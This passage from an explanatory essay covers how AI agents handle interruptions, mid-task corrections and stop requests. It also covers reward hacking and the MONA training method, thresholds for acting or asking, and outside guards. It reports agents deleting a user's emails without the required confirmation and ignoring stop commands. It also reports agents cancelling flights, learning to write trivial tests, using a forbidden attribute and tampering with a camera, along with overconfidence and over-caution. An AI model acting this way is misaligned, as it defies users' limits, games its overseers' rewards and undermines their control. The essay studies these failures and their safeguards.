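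|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5% | 0.1% | 84% | 75% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% | 78% | 60% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62% | 84% | 33% |

The instruction to answer directly hardly affected accuracy on yes/no questions and changed it only modestly on multiple-choice ones. On open-ended questions, which were all math problems, it lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points across the five models whose reasoning stage could be fully disabled. Starting the answer for the model lowered accuracy far more, partly because the researchers scored only the first result and ignored later corrections.

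How often Qwen3-32B reasoned visibly depended on the type of question, even when the underlying problem stayed the same. Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of multiple-choice math questions in two other formats. The model reasoned visibly in 87% of its answers to the originals, in 37% when it only had to say whether a proposed answer was right, and in 90% when it had to produce the answer itself. A model given a candidate answer evidently needs less written working, or at least shows less.

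The 99.7% figure is weak evidence that models can't stop reasoning. The setting removes a separate reasoning stage, and a model that then solves a math problem step by step in its answer hasn't clearly disobeyed an instruction. The 62% that remained after an explicit instruction is better evidence, but it is closer to a failure of action restraint than of action cancellation, because the instruction came before the model had written anything. The study also covers only visible text, so it can't show whether a model that gave only an answer had done less computation.

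The drop in accuracy suggests that models rely heavily on written working to solve open-ended problems. A model that fully obeyed a demand for an immediate answer would often be wrong, and some models may avoid this through leakage. Whether a user would rather wait for a correct answer depends on why they interrupted.

### Taking in new information

To test how the models handle corrections, Wu and colleagues gave them altered problems and restored the original details partway through the reasoning. In one problem, 12 students from each of four grades want to try an escape room that holds six people for 45 minutes at a time, so the whole group needs 360 minutes. The update changes the numbers to ten students per grade and eight people at a time, which makes the correct answer 225 minutes. A model that ignores the update will answer 360.

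Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. The models often questioned whether the update was right and went back to the original problem. The researchers call this self-doubt and attribute roughly 80% of the errors after an update to it, although GPT-OSS rarely showed it. The doubt was misplaced, because the instructions had told the models to expect updates.

After the update, the researchers inserted a short statement, in the model's voice, that it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the loss on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced it on AIME and LiveCodeBench. With the statement, GPT-OSS did equally well on programming problems no matter when the update arrived. Its total reasoning never exceeded 110% of the usual length, so continuing after a late update took much less reasoning than starting again.

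Doubt about inserted text is often useful. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that when researchers altered a model's reasoning, expressions of doubt jumped immediately and returned to normal within about five sentences. They were slightly more common when the model went on to reach the correct answer. An attacker could easily mislead a model that accepted every inserted correction. The statement that stopped the model's self-doubt could therefore cause harm if a program added it to messages regardless of who sent them.

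Agents that act on websites can use corrections too, but not reliably. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 165 tasks with incomplete instructions and supplied the missing requirement 60% of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, completed 55% of the tasks, compared with 13% when it never received the requirement. The other five completed between 22% and 44%. These results show that the agents used the new information, but not how much receiving it late reduced their success rate.

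Voice assistants provide a more direct comparison. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) interrupted four of them mid-speech with new requirements, and none handled more than 48.5% of 200 conversations correctly. One common failure was to acknowledge the interruption without changing the substance of the answer. In the paper's example, a user rules out caffeine, and the assistant agrees but then recommends a drink that contains it.

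In a sample of 48 conversations, failures fell from 92 to 55 when the same information came after the assistant had finished speaking, which suggests that the interruption was a cause. However, the researchers built the test from conversations in which at least one model had already failed. The pass rates therefore probably understate ordinary performance, and some of the improvement might have appeared on any second attempt.

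### Stopping altogether

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting on her email. It began deleting messages without confirmation, and deleted hundreds according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. She ran to the computer to stop it there.

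According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during compaction, when the program shortens a long history to fit the model's input. If so, the agent's restraint failed because the rule was no longer in its input. That doesn't explain why her later commands to stop had no effect. The program may have delivered them too late, or the model may have read them and carried on. A user on a phone couldn't tell which had happened.

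Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, found that compliance with mid-task stop requests differed between models, and that agents that noticed a request did not always stop.

### How far the race model applies

Sending an agent a request mid-task resembles the race between going and stopping, because the request has to enter the model's input before the model issues its next command. The resemblance weakens after that, because the model computes its next token from the whole text, including both the request and the unfinished task. None of these studies identified a separate stopping process inside the model.

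The studies also have no equivalent of the stop-signal reaction time. Wu and colleagues measured how much text a model wrote after an interruption, but a long answer may mean that the model kept working on the problem, not that it was slow to stop.

Trigger failures are a closer parallel. A model's text can sometimes show whether it missed the signal or noticed it and failed to act on it, which a person's key press can't. For example, the voice assistant accepted the rule about caffeine and then broke it. This evidence is imperfect, because a model can acknowledge a request without the acknowledgement affecting what it does next, and it may take a request into account without mentioning it. An agent may also acknowledge the request but stop only after the damage is done, like the agents that cancelled a flight before declining the task.

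For an agent to stop in time, the program has to deliver the request, the model has to notice it, and the model has to act on it:

P(stops in time) = P(delivered in time) × P(noticed, if delivered) × P(acted on, if noticed)

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the agent stops in time in 36% of cases. If the manager made the request impossible to miss, that would rise only to 45%, because the agent would still carry on half the time after noticing it.

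## Ways to make an AI system's actions less rash

The right remedy depends on the kind of failure. A developer can address impulsive choice by changing how far ahead the agent learns to look during training. A rule about when the agent should ask before acting helps with premature action and failed restraint. If the agent won't stop, the program that runs it can block the action regardless of what the agent decides.

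### Why a longer horizon can be dangerous

In the corridor, an agent with a discount factor γ above 0.89 continues to the larger reward. But a longer horizon also gives an agent more reason to take early steps that increase later reward, including steps the developer would object to. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behavior the developer did not want. Multi-step reward hacking requires at least two steps that earn the high reward only in combination.

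*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that AI systems capable of long-term planning are particularly dangerous because any AI plan to take control of humanity would probably be complex and unfold over a long time.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training the agent on a very short horizon and having an overseer supply the foresight. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It changes what the agent learns to maximize when it takes action a in situation s:

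Ordinary training: r + γV(s′)

MONA: r + approval(s, a)

In ordinary training, the agent learns the value V(s′) from later rewards. In MONA, an overseer judges how useful an action looks for the rest of the task, without waiting to see how it turns out. The overseer can be a person, a group of experts or another model.

MONA can still produce patient behavior. Suppose the purchasing agent earns a reward of 3 for taking the 3% discount today and no immediate reward for scheduling a purchase at 20% off next week. Trained only on immediate rewards, it would buy today. If a reviewer adds approval worth 15 for scheduling the later purchase, it will wait.

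### What MONA prevented

The researchers tested the method on a Gemini 1.5 Flash model that wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program depended on how many of those tests it passed.

Suppose an agent writes tests and then a program. The tests earn 0.9 whether they are thorough or easy, but the program earns 0.6 with thorough tests and 1.0 with easy ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favors easy tests, which total 1.9, over thorough ones, which total 1.5. MONA counts only the 0.9 when it trains the test-writing step, so the agent has no reason to make the tests easy.

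The real agents behaved much like this. With ordinary training, they learned to write correct but trivial tests. They earned high rewards, but their programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Agents trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same rewards, and the researchers ran each with ten random seeds.

In a second task, the agent had to decide on simulated loan applications without considering nationality. The researchers built the data so that using nationality would raise the score. After ordinary training, the agent's decisions depended on nationality, even though a monitor penalized any mention of it. When the agent was trained with MONA instead, its decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

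The third task was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, but could earn more by interfering with a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the data Farquhar and colleagues released for this task. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

MONA's approval in the grid came from a nearly ideal source, the calculated values of a policy that already behaved as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. The agent cheated again when the horizon was too long, but some intermediate horizons gave good results even with a lot of noise.

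Heath tested using approval from simple models trained on examples. In the best run, the agent showed no cheating but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

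### The costs of a short horizon

Approval must not depend on what happened after the action. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the result after a fixed model finished the job. The agent learned to influence that model, and nationality affected decisions again. An overseer therefore has to judge plans in advance, which is harder than scoring results.

The agent will also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Because of such drawbacks, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

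MONA does nothing about cheating that takes a single step, and an agent can still gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. It also removes only the incentive that training would provide. A language model may already have learned to plan ahead from its original training text. (Steering a model's activations can shift its time preference more directly, but the evidence so far concerns only what the model writes.)

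A low discount factor is an imperfect substitute for a strict limit on how far ahead an agent looks. Even with γ at 0.5, the agent at the fork gave up 10 now for 200 after four steps of discounting. Farquhar and colleagues describe a variant of MONA that counts rewards fully up to a fixed number of steps and ignores later ones. With a limit of three steps, the 200 would not count unless the overseer approved of pursuing it.

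Short horizons can also cause rash behavior. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) limited how many actions agents could take per task during training. Agents trained with a short limit often ended tasks too early, even when they later had much more time. Starting with a long limit made learning slow and noisy, so the paper proposes raising the limit as training progresses.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) shows that agents that can run out of resources may take more risks when their horizon is short. Suppose a safe option yields 1, while a gamble yields 3 half the time and otherwise yields nothing and ends the job. With one round left, the gamble is better because it yields 1.5 on average. With two rounds left, playing safe first is better because it yields 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 on average, while gambling at once yields 0.5 × (3 + 1.5) = 2.25. An agent that looks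 only one round ahead will gamble every time.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists a limited planning horizon as one possible safety measure, with approval used to restore some of the lost foresight. Treating it as one option among others seems reasonable, because a short horizon is most useful when the main worry is a hidden long-range plan, and it makes impulsive choice worse unless the approval is good.

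### When to act, ask or withhold

An agent with a sensible planning horizon can still act before it knows enough. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out when a program should act, ask the user first or do nothing. The program, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it opened the calendar, asked first or did nothing.

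A simplified version works for the purchasing agent. Let p be the probability that an order is right, B the benefit if it is, C the harm if it is wrong, and A the cost of asking a manager who knows the answer. The expected values are

Act: pB − (1 − p)C

Ask: pB − A

Withhold: 0

If the agent asks, it places the order only when the order is right, so it avoids the harm but pays A either way. Asking is better than withholding if pB > A, and acting is better than asking if (1 − p)C < A. The agent should therefore

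- withhold if p is below A/B
- ask if p is between A/B and 1 − A/C
- act if p is above 1 − A/C

With B = 10, C = 1,000 and A = 1, the two thresholds are 0.1 and 0.999.

| Probability the order is right | Value of acting | Value of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −949.5 | −0.5 | Withhold |
| 0.5 | −495.0 | 4.0 | Ask |
| 0.995 | 4.95 | 8.95 | Ask |
| 0.9995 | 9.50 | 9.00 | Act |

An agent that is 99.5% sure an action is right should still ask first, because a 0.5% chance of losing 1,000 is an average loss of 5, and asking reduces the payoff by only 1. If nobody were available to ask, the agent should act whenever p, the probability that the action is right, was above C/(B + C), or about 0.990, where B is the gain from a right action and C is the loss from a wrong one.

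The benefit B does not affect the upper threshold, because if the order is right, the agent gets B whether or not it asks first. A more attractive order is therefore no reason to skip the question. The mice did the opposite, licking early more often when the drop of water was larger. Urgency, however, can be a good reason to act without asking. If waiting for an answer would reduce the benefit of a correct order by 5, the upper threshold would fall from 0.999 to about 0.994.

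The manager's reliability also matters. Suppose a busy manager approves 10% of wrong orders. Asking then has an expected harm of 100 when the order is wrong, so it is better than withholding only if p is above about 0.92, instead of 0.1. In most of the range where the agent used to ask, it should now do nothing.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a similar rule, under which the agent hands a decision to an expert if its expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the penalty for asking. According to the survey, asking people about facts they may not know wastes their time, and an agent cannot find out what the user wants by looking things up.

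It also warns that a threshold for single decisions may not be best over a whole task. For example, suppose the purchasing agent is 99.95% sure that it has the right supplier for a batch of forty orders. For each order alone, the expected harm is 0.5, which is less than the cost of 1 for asking, so the agent should act without asking. But if the supplier is wrong, all forty orders are wrong, so the total expected harm is 20, and the agent should ask because one question would settle all forty.

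### Making mistakes cheaper

The upper threshold depends heavily on C, so a developer can make an agent safer and less bothersome by making its actions easier to undo. The purchasing agent could use suppliers that allow free cancellation, and an agent that deletes files could move them to a folder from which the user can restore them. This table keeps B at 10 and A at 1.

| Harm if wrong (C) | When to ask | When to act |
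|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | p from 0.1 to 0.999 | p above 0.999 |
| 100 | p from 0.1 to 0.99 | p above 0.99 |
| 10 | p from 0.1 to 0.9 | p above 0.9 |
| 2 | p from 0.1 to 0.5 | p above 0.5 |
| 1 | Never | p above 0.09 |

Horvitz argued that LookOut needs less certainty before opening a calendar window on a large screen, because an unwanted window is less annoying there.

An undo button lowers C only if someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose the harm is 10 if the order is cancelled, but there is a 10% chance that nobody notices until the full harm of 1,000 has occurred. The average harm is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109, so the agent should still ask unless it is at least 99.1% sure.

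### When the agent's confidence is wrong

The rule needs a value for p, which agents tend to overestimate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 100 difficult software tasks. Another agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
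|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Suppose an agent is always 77% sure it is right but is right only 22% of the time. If a correct action gains 10 (B), asking loses 1 (A) and a mistake loses only 4 (C), the upper threshold is 0.75, so the agent acts without asking. It expects to gain 6.8 on average but loses 0.9, whereas asking would have gained 1.2.

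Simple statistical rescaling can correct the average estimate. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it nearly eliminated the gap between confidence and success. But the original estimates barely distinguished good work from bad. A successful piece of work received a higher estimate than a failed one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If an agent's estimates contain no information, rescaling gives every action the same probability, 35% here, and with C at 1,000 the agent would ask about every action.

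Estimates made during the work were not much better. GPT and Claude usually became less confident as they worked, but their confidence fell about as much when they were succeeding as when they were failing. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. It may also have helped Claude and Gemini tell good work from bad, although those differences could be due to chance.

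Training can improve an agent's estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small Qwen model state its confidence c at each step of simulated household tasks. The training rewarded each statement with

1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the task eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is 30%, stating 0.3 earns 0.79 on average and stating 0.9 earns only 0.43, so the agent does best by being honest. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. It mostly learned which tasks it tends to fail, however. It was much worse at telling whether a particular attempt was going wrong, which is what an agent needs to know before a risky step.

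*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) presents a method that corrects confidence using the record of an agent's whole attempt. The method did better than others on eight benchmarks. Because it needs the whole record, it is better suited to deciding whether to accept finished work than to deciding the next step.

Even an accurate confidence estimate won't make an agent less rash if the agent ignores it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made little difference.

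The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models listed, but every score was still below zero, so each model would have done better by never answering. Enforcing a threshold from outside makes a model act on its doubt but does not correct its overconfidence.

High thresholds are also hard to check. To be 95% sure that an agent is wrong less than once in 1,000 actions, a developer would need to see about 3,000 actions without an error. Few developers will have that much evidence about rare, high-stakes actions, so making those actions reversible is usually a better plan than relying on the agent's 99.9% confidence.

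Agents can also be too cautious. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models that can recognize when a request needs clarification still ask for it when they already have good grounds to act. Simply encouraging caution can make this worse. Permission to stop, for example, led GPT-6 Astra to abandon sound projects.

### Blocking actions from outside

A developer who doesn't trust the agent's judgment can add a program that checks each action before it takes effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early version for reinforcement learning, called a shield. A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. Shielding resembles precommitment, except that the developer, rather than the agent, removes the unsafe options.

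The developer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or next happen. The developer also supplies a simplified model of how the environment can respond. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves that the model allows, and finds every situation from which the agent can stay safe forever. A shield then permits only actions that are certain to lead to another such situation.

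One of the paper's examples is a water tank that holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. Each second, between 0 and 1 liter flows out, and between 1 and 2 liters flow in if a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

If the agent opens the valve at 94 liters and nothing flows out, up to 6 liters could enter before the valve can close, filling the tank. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 liters. Closing the valve at 3 liters could empty the tank within three seconds, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 liters. In both cases, the shield intervenes while the water level is still safe.

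If the model is correct, the shield guarantees that the agent never breaks the rule, even early in training when it acts almost at random. The shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation under the model. In tests on grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari game and the tank, shielded agents obeyed their rules and did at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned faster. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

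The guarantee fails if the model is wrong. If the inflow could reach 3 liters a second, opening the valve at 93 liters could add 9 liters and flood the room, and the shield would allow it. A tank is easy to model, but it is much harder to list everything that could happen after an agent sends an email or changes a company's database.

The shield also has to stay on after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield replaces. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether an agent ignores such overrides or adapts to them depends on its learning method.

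A few rules would be easy to enforce on a purchasing agent. The payment system could reject any order above $10,000 without a manager's approval, and reject every order after the manager presses a stop button. The button would work even if the agent didn't notice the stop request or decided not to obey it. If the agent ran a script that sends forty orders, the system would have to check each payment, not just the command that starts the script.

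A rule that the traveler must always have a seat could also have stopped the seven models that cancelled a flight they could not rebook. A shield enforcing that rule would block the cancellation until the agent had secured another seat. But no formal rule can cover every rash action. A shield can block a foolish order for $9,000 of spare parts only if someone has defined what makes an order foolish.

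*JANUS* (2026) replaces the formal rule with a trained model that predicts delayed risks from the steps an agent has taken so far and intervenes before an unsafe action. On four safety benchmarks, it made attacks on agents succeed less often, and the agents could still do ordinary tasks. The model can handle situations that nobody could describe in temporal logic, but it can be wrong and doesn't provide a guarantee like the shield's.

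### Wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed actions

A guard can block a harmless action or allow a harmful one, and making it stricter usually reduces the second kind of mistake but increases the first. In 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a check on a coding agent's actions that blocked fewer harmless actions but allowed more harmful ones after an extra stage of review was added.

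The better setting depends on how common harmful actions are and how much damage they do. This table compares two imaginary guards for an agent that attempts 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Strict guard | Lenient guard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmless actions blocked | 10% | 1% |
| Share of harmful actions missed | 5% | 20% |
| Harmless actions blocked | 9,990 | 999 |
| Harmful actions missed | 5 | 20 |

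The strict guard prevents 15 more harmful actions but raises 8,991 more false alarms. It is worth using if one harmful action is worse than about 600 false alarms. If each false alarm takes one minute of a manager's time, the break-even point is about ten hours of work per harmful action prevented.

About 99% of the strict guard's alarms are false because harmful actions are rare. A manager who has to review every alarm may start approving the flagged actions without looking, and the strict guard would then lose much of its advantage.

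A developer could apply a guard's strict setting to payments and permanent deletions, and its lenient setting to actions that are easy to undo. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 actions are irreversible, the strict setting would cause at most 200 false alarms.
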